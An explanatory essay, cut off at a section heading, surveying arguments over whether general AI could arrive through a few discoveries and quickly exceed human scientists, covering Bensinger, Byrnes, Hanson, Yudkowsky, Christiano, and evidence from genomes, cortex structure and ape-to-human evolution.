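# Could general-purpose AI be easy once the method is found, and are humans far from the ceiling in science?

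## The two claims and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that could learn and do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, unlike a chess program, which does only one thing. Many forecasts of how AGI will arrive combine two claims. The first is that AGI may depend on one or a few discoveries, after which building it and improving it past human level would take little further work. The second is that a machine built for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) could far exceed humans in those subjects, because natural selection never shaped the human brain for them.

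If both claims hold, it could take only a few years or less to go from having no AGI to having machines far better than any living scientist. The rival view, gradualism, is that AI will go through many useful intermediate stages, each only somewhat better than the last. That would give governments and everyone else more time to notice and respond.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, stated the case briefly in MIRI's April 2023 essay on why he expects disaster, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. By general intelligence he means whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics), although they evolved with no selection for either. He claims that once people can build a machine with that ability at all, it will probably outperform humans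 by a wide margin, either immediately or very soon after. This is the first of the essay's ten points. Most of the others concern whether anyone could control such a machine, and a reader can accept or reject the first without them.

Bensinger noticed that some definitions of AGI might already include GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released the month before. So he defined a more demanding standard, STEM-level AGI: an AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences about as well as humans do. This machinery doesn't include knowledge, so such a system might be poor at physics because, like many clever people, it had never studied any. In a follow-up, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), Bensinger concedes that "basic mental machinery" is vague. As a small child, the mathematician John von Neumann lacked some of it but had whatever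 grows into it, and the line between the two may not be sharp. For readers who dislike the vagueness, he offers a test of whether the AI can match a smart human in one hard science, across all the work that scientists in that field do. He expects that any AI able to pass could learn the other sciences too.

His example of what falls short is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. It reasons very well, but only about sequences of positions on a Go board. Nobody can simulate the physical world in full detail the way a program can simulate a board, so a scientist has to keep choosing how much detail to consider and which few questions are worth the effort, in fields where no one has written down the rules.

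### Definitions of AGI, and how developers build AI now

Other writers define AGI differently, so a forecast of what happens "after AGI" starts from a different point under each definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. (Its term "general-purpose AI" sets a much lower bar, covering any system that can do a variety of tasks, including ordinary chatbots.) *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult, whose abilities it divides into ten equally weighted areas, including general knowledge, reasoning and memory. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. A system could score 100% without having a scientist's skills,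 because the tests cover what educated people commonly can do and leave out specialist skill.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, requires much more of an AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), his example of what one could do is write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, all without human help. He cares more about whether a system can work out things it does not yet know than about how much it knows at the start.

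Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units loosely inspired by brain cells. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. Developers feed the network an enormous number of examples, and a training algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. A large language model is a neural network trained this way on a vast amount of text, and it can write, summarise, translate or program. Most large language models use the Transformer, a network design from 2017. Its "attention" mechanism lets the model draw most on the parts of the input that matter most, such as the words that determine a sentence's meaning.

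In the second stage of training, developers often use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good outputs and penalising it for bad ones. Human raters can judge the outputs or, in mathematics and programming, software can check whether the answer is right.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and it is a fair guide to the expense. Bengio and colleagues say that the first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Answering one question with the finished model takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

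### Bensinger's reasons

MIRI has never published a full list of its reasons for expecting STEM-level AGI to be very powerful, as Bensinger himself points out. The nearest thing is the list in his earlier essay. In his order, it runs:

1. Humans are not near a cognitive ceiling, and even narrow AI, built for a single task, often shoots past the whole human range at that task. Scientific reasoning would be an odd exception.
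2. Human brains are full of biases and inefficiencies. Scientists and mathematicians have many times taken decades over advances that were technically simple.
3. People are very bad at some of the most basic operations in STEM. They can barely multiply smallish multi-digit numbers in their heads. A machine could in principle hold thousands of complex mathematical structures in working memory at once and operate on them all.
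4. Nothing in our ancestors' environment selected directly for STEM ability, beyond such things as telling four objects from five. Science and writing are also so recent that evolution has had very little time to improve us at them.
5. Engineers can deliberately optimise an AI for mathematics and engineering, and they have many tools that evolution lacked.
6. Software gets better with more compute. Human intelligence does not.
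7. Current machine learning spends far more compute on finding a capable system than on running it, and Bensinger expects the same of AGI. (Whoever can afford to train one could then afford to run a great many copies.)
8. The world probably has more than enough compute already, if anyone knew how to train an AGI in a remotely efficient way.

He adds that any one of several advantages would put the machine ahead, and that an AI would reach human level and stay there for long only if its abilities fell within a narrow range. He also thinks that comparing the machine with one human scientist understates the stakes, because a mind that knew all the sciences could combine them and found new ones, and so have a greater effect than the separate sciences added together.

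Half of this list is about the weaknesses of human scientists, and half is about the advantages of machines. The claim about discoveries appears only in the last item, where the hardware already exists but the knowledge is missing, and in the opening condition that people can build such a system at all. Concluding that it would take "a few discoveries, and then little work" requires further premises, which Byrnes supplies and Bensinger mostly does not.

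### Five propositions

Between them the two claims contain at least five propositions, and people who argue about the future of AI often run them together.

- Undiscovered method: a discovery on which AGI depends is still to come.
- Jump: when it comes, it will lift AI well above the past trend.
- Little remaining work: from that point, reaching AGI and going beyond it will take little more research and engineering.
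- Headroom: the best human performance in science lies far below the best that is physically possible.
- Fast crossing: once AI reaches human level in science, it will get through much of that headroom quickly.

The undiscovered method could differ from current ones by a little or a lot. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes this point in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), where a paradigm is a basic way of building AI that leaves room for many improvements within it. He lists the main advances that led to modern language models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning (the training of many-layered networks on large amounts of data) in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2022, and models that reason step by step before they answer in 2024. AGI might branch off from this line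 near its end or near its beginning. Alexander thinks it will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and probably deep learning as well. So when two people agree that AGI "needs a new paradigm", one may mean a single further advance on this list and the other a fresh start from an early point on it.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) gives a standard measure for the jump. It defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would predict. Its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. If a test score has been rising by 2 points a year and a new system adds 20 points at once, the discontinuity is ten years.

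AI Impacts acknowledges that extrapolating the earlier trend takes judgment, and that judgment can change the result a lot. Suppose a measure stood at 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive years and then jumped to 64. Someone who sees a yearly doubling will count the jump as three years of progress, because going from 8 to 64 takes three doublings. Someone who draws a straight line from 1 to 8 will count it as 24 years, because the measure had risen 7 points in three years and then jumped by 56.

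Neither headroom nor a jump implies the other. For example, progress could be gradual even with enormous headroom. Suppose the best mathematician physics allows could do a thousand times as much as the best human one, and AI matched humans and then improved by 10% a year. It would take about 72 years to close the gap, without any break in the trend.

Suppose a small laboratory finds a new training method that takes its chemistry system from the level of a school pupil to that of a good research chemist within a month. On the old trend this would have taken forty years, so it is a very large discontinuity. But the method learns from the records of human chemists, and the jump stops near human level because, once the system has caught up with them, each further small gain takes ten times the compute of the last.

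Progress can also be fast without any jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* addresses the confusion between discontinuous progress and progress that is continuous but fast. The forecaster Tom Davidson models the fast, continuous kind. He predicts that AIs will go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, measured by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and that significantly superhuman AIs will follow within another year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

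AI could reach superintelligence quickly even if the research needed is not easy. Byrnes guesses that 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive results of a new paradigm from superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. By his account, *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, has millions of person-years of research over the same stretch, roughly a hundred thousand times as much. Yet the world in that scenario also changes within months, because the effort going into AI research grows even faster than the difficulty.

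### Who holds which

Byrnes accepts all five propositions. He expects that there is a compact learning method that the human brain has and language models lack, and he thinks superintelligence would follow within two years after AI based on this method first looks relevant to AGI.

Bensinger is confident that AI can go far beyond humans in science and that it will get there quickly. He expects some developers to have dangerously capable systems within five years of the "invention" of STEM-level AGI, meaning the point when a developer correctly sees that it can build one within a year. He doesn't commit to the view that this requires an undiscovered method. In 2023 he was not confident either way about whether models like GPT-4 would scale up to doing science as well as smart humans.

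His MIRI colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the same side but emphasize different points. Yudkowsky holds that neither human ability nor human learning speed sets an upper limit for AGI. He has also strongly emphasized AI that improves AI. Byrnes considers this irrelevant because he thinks the critical period is already over by the time an AI is that good at research.

Bensinger quotes Soares as arguing that results depend very unevenly on the quality of thought. Someone who is 90% of the way to working out how to build molecular machines cannot build machines with 90% of the impact. Soares also says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of trained software engineers' time that he could not do with a million hours of six-year-olds' time. This argument concerns what a given level of ability can achieve, so it could be right even if ability itself rose smoothly.

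The economist Robin Hanson is the most doubtful of the sceptics. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, from Astral Codex Ten, recounts his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, in which he expected AI to develop as the Industrial Revolution did, over decades or centuries, with many people inventing many technologies that each make others possible. That leaves little room for a decisive discovery or a sudden jump in progress. AI Impacts is more cautious. It has found no convincing argument that a large discontinuity is more likely in AI than in technologies generally, where such discontinuities are very rare, and it considers the question open. This conclusion concerns only the jump, so one could accept it and still believe that humans are far from the ceiling in science.

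Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and the best-known gradualist, also rejects the jump. But as Bensinger reads him, even Christiano doesn't expect superintelligence to come long after AI that does science about as well as people. He disagrees with MIRI about how AI reaches that level, which Bensinger in 2023 understood him to place several decades after GPT-4.

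## Whether general intelligence has a simple design

Byrnes expects a sudden jump because he thinks a "simple(ish) core" lies behind everything people do with their minds. This core would be a single method for learning any subject, compact enough for a small team to write down, so someone could find it all at once. If general intelligence is instead a large collection of separate tricks, people will have to find them one by one, and progress will probably look gradual.

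*Foom & Doom 1* offers the brain as proof that a simple method for general intelligence exists. The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, handles much of our perception, planning and reasoning. The paper describes it as more or less one learning system, with about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for building it have to fit into the genome, which is small. Humans developed farming, science, computers and rocketry without any change to this brain design.

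People can learn new trades without new brains. Byrnes points out that someone given the controls of an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot will get better at using it within hours, with no research project to adapt them to the job. He also cites farming and rocketry. Farming may be his weakest example, since hunter-gatherers were burning undergrowth and tending wild food plants long before anyone sowed a field. Rocketry is a stronger one. This versatility is evidence that the brain is general, but a general system can still be complicated. Some of the versatility also comes from shared knowledge, since no one person invented rocketry and each engineer learned most of it from other people.

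### How much a genome can hold

The genome argument rests on the size of human DNA, which is about 3.1 billion base pairs long. Each position holds one of four letters, so it carries at most 2 bits of information. The total is at most 6.2 billion bits, or roughly 775 megabytes, for the whole body, including the liver, the bones and the immune system. People carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the copies are nearly identical, so the second adds little information.

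An adult brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Recording a single bit about each would take 12.5 million megabytes, about 16,000 times the size of the genome. So the genome can't specify the brain's connections one by one. It has to encode rules for growing the wiring and for changing it with experience.

The genome's 775 megabytes leave plenty of room for a complicated design. As plain text, they would fill about 1,300 long novels. The brain's share must be much smaller, because a lot of DNA is repetitive or has no known function, but nobody knows how much smaller. One critic commenting on Byrnes's essay imagined that the brain's method might consist of 20 separate innovations, each hard to work out, and observed that the genome could easily hold 20. A small genome also doesn't guarantee a general learner, because compact rules can evidently build specialised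 machinery too. Spiders spin webs without lessons, and foals walk within hours of birth.

The bound also covers only the initial design, not what a brain learns in a lifetime. A newborn has a complete genome but knows no physics, so anyone who built the machine equivalent of a newborn would still have to give it whatever experience turns an infant into a physicist.

Even a short design can be very hard to find. There are 2<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>301</sup>, different programs of just 1,000 bits, the length of one longish sentence. No one could try them all, so a searcher depends on hints and partial successes. Evolution must have had partial successes, because it works by small changes, most of which have to be useful when they appear. The same critic argued that the brain's method must therefore be an accumulation of many innovations, each of some use without the rest, though he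 granted that one of them might still supply most of the value. Another commenter replied that people copying the brain could still lack partial successes, and compared them to someone copying a modern steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

A simple design can still take years to find. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who expects slower progress than Byrnes does, commented that a 30-page guide could convey much of what is at the core of modern language models. It still took many years of research to develop them. In a language model, the short training recipe corresponds to the genome, and the enormous set of learned weights corresponds to the synapses. The genome argument therefore makes it plausible that a compact learning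 method can produce general intelligence, but it gives no reason to think that AI researchers have yet to find one.

### Whether the cortex is uniform

Byrnes's argument for that further step relies on the cortex, because he thinks it runs a learning method nobody has yet worked out. In his essay he asserts without argument that the cortex is uniform, though the idea has a long history. In 1978 the American neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole cortex repeats one basic circuit, a narrow column of cells, and that areas do different jobs mainly because they connect to different things. Most of the cortex does have about six layers, whether the area handles sight, touch or language.

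The best evidence for Mountcastle's idea comes from brains with unusual inputs. Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rerouted nerves in newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That area developed cells tuned to lines at particular angles, as the visual cortex does, and the animals could see with it. However, its map was less orderly than a normal one, and their vision was less sharp. Similarly, in people who have been blind since early childhood, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and they make mistakes if researchers disrupt it with magnetic pulses.

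However, the structure of the cortex visibly varies from area to area. In humans and other primates, the main visual area has more than twice as many nerve cells under each square millimetre of surface as most other areas. The main motor area has little or no visible fourth layer. Cells at the front of a monkey's brain receive far more connections than similar cells in its visual cortex. Some of these differences begin before experience could have caused them. Chemical signals mark out the areas in the embryo. Researchers have given mice a partial second copy of the area that handles touch from the whiskers by adding an extra source of one such signal.

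Both bodies of evidence fit a middle position, in which the brain has one basic learning circuit whose settings vary by region. That might be enough for Byrnes's purposes, since settings are easier to specify than separate designs. But the ferrets and the Braille readers mostly show one kind of perception replacing another, so they are weaker evidence that the circuit that learns to see also allows a person to invent a theory.

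The brain also has learning systems besides the cortex. In the discussion under *Foom & Doom 1*, one commenter claimed that only the cerebellum, not the cortex, can learn a conditioned response, such as blinking at a tone that usually comes before a puff of air. Another pointed out that the simplest form of that blink does depend on the cerebellum, but if there is a gap between the tone and the puff, the animal also needs its hippocampus and part of its frontal cortex. Learned fear depends on the amygdala, so even these very basic kinds of learning involve several systems. A third commenter, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, thought the cortex was probably doing much the same thing as a language model and that whatever AI lacks is more likely to be in the older regions underneath.

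Byrnes accepts that the cortex needs some of these partners. He replies that AI researchers already know about the other ingredients, such as learning from prediction errors, and use them where they help. On his account, only the cortex's own method is missing. Dozens of theories try to explain what its six layers do, but they contradict one another, and none has led to a practically useful simulation. He takes this as a sign that something important remains to be found. But we would also expect dozens of failed theories if the cortex had no simple method.

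### Few insights or many

Hanson has argued since 2008 that there is no such secret. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects his blog debate with Yudkowsky on the question, along with some later posts. One of Hanson's main examples is Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and then use those to build still better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. If a few key insights were enough to pull far ahead of everyone else, his team should have done so, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubts that even seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because useful tools also depend on thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large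 community of makers and users.

He thinks minds are like that too. In a 2010 post he compares them to cities. A city works well by getting many interdependent details right, so nobody expects a genius to discover the theory of cities and build one that makes all the others obsolete.

Hanson thought that method matters less, and knowledge more, than people suppose, so he admired Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team typed common-sense facts into a database by hand. Lenat had earlier written Eurisko, a program that could modify some of its own rules, and concluded from it that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. He thought a system with enough knowledge could start to read and learn for itself.

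Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. His test was to replace every English name in a program with a random string of letters and see what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before. Cyc would be left with some counting and simple logic, because its link between the tokens "Paris" and "France" refers to a city and a country only in the mind of the person reading it. Hanson answered that scrambling every word would ruin a human conversation as well. Yudkowsky argued more broadly that people underrate the mental machinery that makes facts usable. They can't observe it in themselves, but they do notice what they know, so they credit their abilities to that knowledge.

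The two met again for a live debate in 2011, and *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson, 2011) reduces their disagreement to how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. Yudkowsky's evidence for big insights included the tendency of people who do well at one mental task to do well at others, which suggests a common factor, and the many known failings of human reasoning. Hanson replied that the correlation could come from brain chemistry or from clever people marrying each other, and that there is little reason to think people with high IQs have a piece of mental architecture that others lack. The failings might result from thinking quickly and with little effort. For his own view, he cited the lore of older AI researchers, who usually recognised each new design as a rearrangement of earlier ones, and research on innovation, which finds that most of the value comes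 from many small improvements.

By 2019, Robin Hanson was describing intelligence as a matter of having many tools, none of them fully general. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview with the forecasting project AI Impacts, he says that academic subjects often boil down to a simple essence, while living organisms and industries advance through many little things, and he expects intelligence to be more like an organism. He thought AI researchers could not yet solve, as a whole, the range of small, messy problems that even insects handle. He said his view would shift if he saw examples of a single innovation greatly improving a system's performance, and in particular proof of important design differences between human brains and those of other primates.

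Both men can now cite language models as evidence for their views. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of their predictions, judges that Hanson probably did a little better. In 2011 he had said that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods harder, and the review credits him with describing how modern deep learning took off. It also agrees with him that progress in AI takes many insights rather than a few, citing OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred small ways. Readers disputed this. One replied that the key idea of the Transformer was very simple, that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in using far more compute, and that the first system to reach a new level is often full of hacks that later versions turn out not to need. Another thought that sending modern chips back to 2008 might have led people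 to invent the Transformer, but that sending only the research papers would have taken them a long way even on the computers they had.

Cyc has done badly as a model for AI. Its company claims about 25 million hand-entered axioms, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, but language models have far outstripped it by learning from ordinary text. They need an enormous amount of content, as Hanson said a mind would, but they absorbed it through one general method, and nobody had to build separate tools for law, French and chemistry. That is surprising on Hanson's view. It also surprised Yudkowsky, who had been dismissive of large, simple neural networks and had thought that insight would matter much more than compute.

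### Why nobody has found it yet

A simple method for general intelligence would be worth a fortune, so anyone who thinks one exists has to explain why nobody has found it. Byrnes associates this objection with Christiano, who finds it natural to assume that if something is easy and very profitable, somebody has already done it.

AI Impacts examines a closely related argument, which it calls "one algorithm". If a technology is simple, people might discover it in a few steps, perhaps only one, and if it is also valuable, each step should bring a lot of progress at once. AI Impacts lists some reasons to suspect that intelligence is this simple. For example, it evolved fairly quickly, and a large class of intellectual work might require little beyond the mental moves needed for Go. But people have invented many simple things, and big jumps in progress are still rare. The claim that intelligence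 is simpler than all of those inventions needs a strong reason, and AI Impacts knows of none. It would find the argument compelling if there were such a reason and if very simple innovations caused jumps more often than its survey of history suggests.

Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely come many years later than they could have. But some do, and his examples include wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, whose thickest part is nearer to where batters tend to hit the ball. He adds the theory of causal inference, which tells researchers when they can conclude that one thing causes another. Statisticians were confused about it for decades, he says, until Judea Pearl and others produced a simple and elegant framework.

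These cases show that people can overlook simple, useful ideas, but none of those ideas had anything like today's AI industry looking for it. Few engineers spent their careers on luggage, and Bitcoin became valuable because people adopted it, which nobody could have predicted from its design. A better comparison would be something that many brilliant people had tried hard to find. Byrnes suggested the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers with a million-dollar prize attached. It was still unproven when he wrote in 2025, and a proof found with AI followed in November 2026. He doubted that billions of dollars would necessarily have settled it, and thought the eventual proof might still be elegant, as many hard-to-find proofs are.

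The strength of the objection depends on how many people have looked in the right place with adequate hardware. Most of the money in AI goes into language models, and most neuroscientists are not trying to extract a learning algorithm they could run on a computer. Hardware may also have been a bottleneck. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* put the computation a human brain does in a lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and estimated that this amount of computation cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. If a brain-like method has to run at that scale before it does anything impressive, very few people could have tested one until recently, and their failure to find it is weak evidence that no such method exists.

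Byrnes can't make much use of this defence, because he guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. If so, many hobbyists and students already own the hardware, which makes it more surprising that none of them has found the method. He therefore has to suppose that the method is harder to find than he would if it needed more compute.

### Whether deep learning is already the core

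A simpler explanation for why no one has announced the discovery is that it has already happened. AI Impacts includes this among its reasons for thinking intelligence might be simple. Existing deep learning techniques may need only more hardware and some adjustment. Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, takes a similar view in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, where he argues that evolution gave humans a fairly general learning process and that machine learning has one too. In his view, AI systems differ mainly in the data they learn from, and greater scale makes both brains and machines more capable.

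Some of Byrnes's commenters agreed. One cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who has written that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter added that several newer network designs perform about as well as the Transformer but not substantially better, which suggests that scale matters more than the particular design. He suspected that people keep expecting to find a simple core elsewhere because unexplored ideas always look simpler than explored ones. Another commenter replied that the designs might all have stalled at the same level because they share a flawed approach.

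Byrnes thinks general intelligence has a simple design. *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that large language models still get most of their ability from copying human text. A model learning to predict text gets feedback on every word, whereas with reinforcement learning it may work through a long attempt and find out only at the end whether the answer was right. He estimates that even if half of the training compute went to reinforcement learning, this might supply only 0.01% of the information the model takes in. He also notes that models still write out their reasoning in mostly readable language. If reinforcement learning had remade their thinking, he would expect that reasoning to become as opaque to us as an advanced mathematician's notes are to a teenager.

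The 0.01% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because Byrnes himself believes that intelligence has a simple core. One of his readers pointed out that a complete reinforcement learning program can fit in about 500 lines of code, and that general habits of reasoning may take up very little information while mattering far more than any number of facts. If the core of intelligence is compact, a model could acquire it in very few bits. Byrnes has stronger evidence from studies suggesting that models without this extra training can reach similar results given enough attempts, though he warns that some of those studies are old by the field's standards.

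He says language models lack a certain kind of "figuring things out", especially over long periods, and he believes they will never have it. He admits he finds it tricky to turn this into predictions about what the models won't be able to do, which makes his view hard to test. When a model solves a famous problem, he can reply that it combined ideas people already had. He said as much about the mathematical results of mid-2026, which experts could follow with the concepts they already knew.

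Byrnes's own examples suggest some tests. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, rediscovered and then surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created one. Byrnes expects that a language model trained without any grammatical text would never do that. If a system built from today's methods started with little or no human writing and worked out its own language, or a large body of new mathematics, that would be strong evidence against his claim that today's methods lack the core. If a quite different design did so first, and with much less compute, Pope would have to explain why the learning method had mattered so much.

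A more practical test is how an AI takes on an unfamiliar job. Byrnes says that when people who work on language models are asked how to make an AI run a restaurant, they tend to talk about collecting files from successful restaurateurs or building a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. A human owner needs neither, and a system with the core wouldn't either. Greenblatt agrees that the difference is real, but doubts that it matters much if the AI can prepare its own training quickly and cheaply. He was not committed to either side in 2025, when he gave language models about a 65% chance of being the main route to AGI if it arrived before 2035.

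## What the step from ape to human shows about sudden gains

If general intelligence has a simple core, a small change in the design of a mind could produce a very large gain in what it can do. This may already have happened once, when apes evolved into humans. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains share the same plan and the same main parts.
2. The most obvious difference is size, since ours are three or four times larger.
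3. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually over a few million years, which is a short time in evolution.
4. Humans have been to the Moon. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks.
5. So fairly small changes to a mind can have enormous effects.
6. Something similar could happen as people improve AI, even if each improvement looks small.

People in this debate disagree about whether changes in the brain explain how humans reached the Moon, and about whether AI development is likely to repeat what happened in evolution.

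Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to use human evolution to estimate how much intelligence a species gains by investing more in its brain. He argues that natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if quadrupling the brain of *Australopithecus*, an ape-like relative of our ancestors, had been enough to make a human, it would probably have happened much sooner. He concludes that most of the difference lies in the brain's algorithms, its methods of processing information, rather than its size. But the difference in size does show that the better algorithms needed about four times as much hardware, not a hundred times. That is evidence against the view that each equal step up in intelligence requires multiplying the hardware.

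Yudkowsky also argues from the energy use of the human brain, which is about a fifth of the body's total. Our ancestors' brains grew, and he infers that better algorithms had made additional brain tissue more valuable, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, we would expect a mutation that let the brain do the same work with slightly less energy to lead to a smaller brain, with the saved energy going to something else, such as the immune system. He admits that he can't get a number out of this. It shows only that the benefits of a bigger brain weren't falling off sharply.

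Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on brain size in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* they treat the human brain as a larger, slightly improved chimpanzee brain, and suggest that our ancestors crossed a threshold. They compare this to a nuclear chain reaction. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. Whether the reaction grows or dies out depends on how many new neutrons each one leads to on average. If the number is 0.99, about one neutron will remain after a thousand rounds for every 23,000 at the start. If it is 1.01, there will be about 21,000 for every one at the start. Adding a little more uranium can make this difference, although each atom behaves as it did before.

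They don't know what the threshold was for humans. It may have been language, or abstract thought, or a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough at once. So they can't say how close AI is to a threshold of its own. Reaching it might take a model three or four times larger, or a completely different design and a decade of research.

Size alone now seems unlikely to explain why humans gained so much over other apes. By the supplement's own figures, which include an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, language models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, equivalent to repeating the increase in size from chimpanzee to human five or six times. The models improved enormously, but they went through useful intermediate stages, and none got as far ahead of the others as humans did of the other apes.

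### How different the brains and genomes are

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts the cells in a brain by dissolving the tissue into an even suspension and counting the nuclei in small samples. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, compared with an estimated 28 billion in chimpanzees and 33 billion in gorillas, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*. In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, she and her colleagues find that our brains follow the same rules as those of other primates. A human brain weighs what a primate brain with that many neurons should weigh, and its ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons elsewhere is not the highest among primates. Only the total number of neurons is remarkable, and they suggest that our ancestors could support so many because they overcame a shortage of energy that still limits the other apes.

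If so, Yudkowsky's inference from the brain's energy use is weaker than it looks, because more food could have supported larger brains without any better algorithms. The finding is also in some tension with his view that the main difference is algorithmic. If humans are mostly scaled-up apes, their history suggests that scaling up the same design can produce surprising new abilities, as people who expect AGI to come from scaling already believe. If the difference is a new algorithm, their history is better evidence for Byrnes's view. Neuron counts can't settle the question, since two brains with the same number of neurons might process information very differently.

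The total number of neurons is also an imperfect guide to ability. An African elephant has 257 billion, three times as many as a person, but Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 97.5% of them in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The elephant therefore has far fewer neurons in its cortex than humans, who have about 16 billion there by the estimate in *The uniqueness of the human brain*. But the number of cortical neurons is an imperfect guide too, since one count of the long-finned pilot whale found about 37 billion.

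Some parts of the brain may also differ in relative size. The prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, takes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's, according to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*. Those figures come from the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann in the early twentieth century, and later researchers have disagreed about whether the human prefrontal cortex is larger than expected for a primate with a brain as big as ours.

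The often-quoted figure that humans and chimpanzees share 98 or 99% of their DNA is based on single-letter differences in the stretches that line up. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) also compared the rest, including repetitive regions that earlier methods could not read. Across the apes, between 12.5% and 27.3% of a genome did not line up one to one with another species' genome. This range covers several pairs of species, so it is not the distance between humans and chimpanzees, and much of the mismatch lies in repetitive regions that change quickly and are difficult to align. The genes are much more alike. At least 99% of human genes have a counterpart in each of the other apes, although slightly more than 1,000 genes per species appear to be gains, duplications or losses compared with humans.

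Humans have some genes of their own, such as *NOTCH2NL*, that researchers associate with the evolution of the frontal cortex. Small changes in when genes are active may also have mattered. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that such changes helped enlarge our brains by prolonging growth before birth. Yoo and colleagues date the split between the two lineages to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, so the changes were quick by evolutionary standards. But nobody knows how many of the differences between the genomes affect how we think, so it would be premature to call the changes few.

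### Christiano's reply

Christiano accepts that our ancestors' abilities rose unusually fast. His explanation, in a 2018 essay called *Takeoff speeds*, is that natural selection had previously been favouring other things. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on designing technology, doing science or adding to a body of shared knowledge. We shouldn't be surprised, then, if some simple change would make chimpanzees much better at these things. Natural selection has no foresight, so it could not favour an ability because it would be valuable to distant descendants. It also works mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching others, even when the group gains a great deal. (Bensinger uses much the same history to argue that humans are far from the ceiling in science.)

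Christiano argues that progress tends to be smooth in whatever people or natural selection are optimising, but can be abrupt in everything else. For example, mobile phones suddenly became good torches when their makers added a bright light for the camera. A company trying to build torches would have sold dimmer versions first, so its progress would have been more gradual.

AI developers are more like the torch company because they want their systems to be useful and check for usefulness at every step. If generality makes AI much more useful, they will try to add some as early as possible, even if the result is slow or expensive. The first general AI should therefore be fairly weak but still useful. An AI only as sophisticated as a chimpanzee could do valuable work if people had built it for that purpose, whereas nobody has bred chimpanzees for such work. Christiano is not certain of this,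 and he told Astral Codex Ten that he still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, an abrupt rise from weak AI to superintelligence.

### Whether developers would see the jump coming

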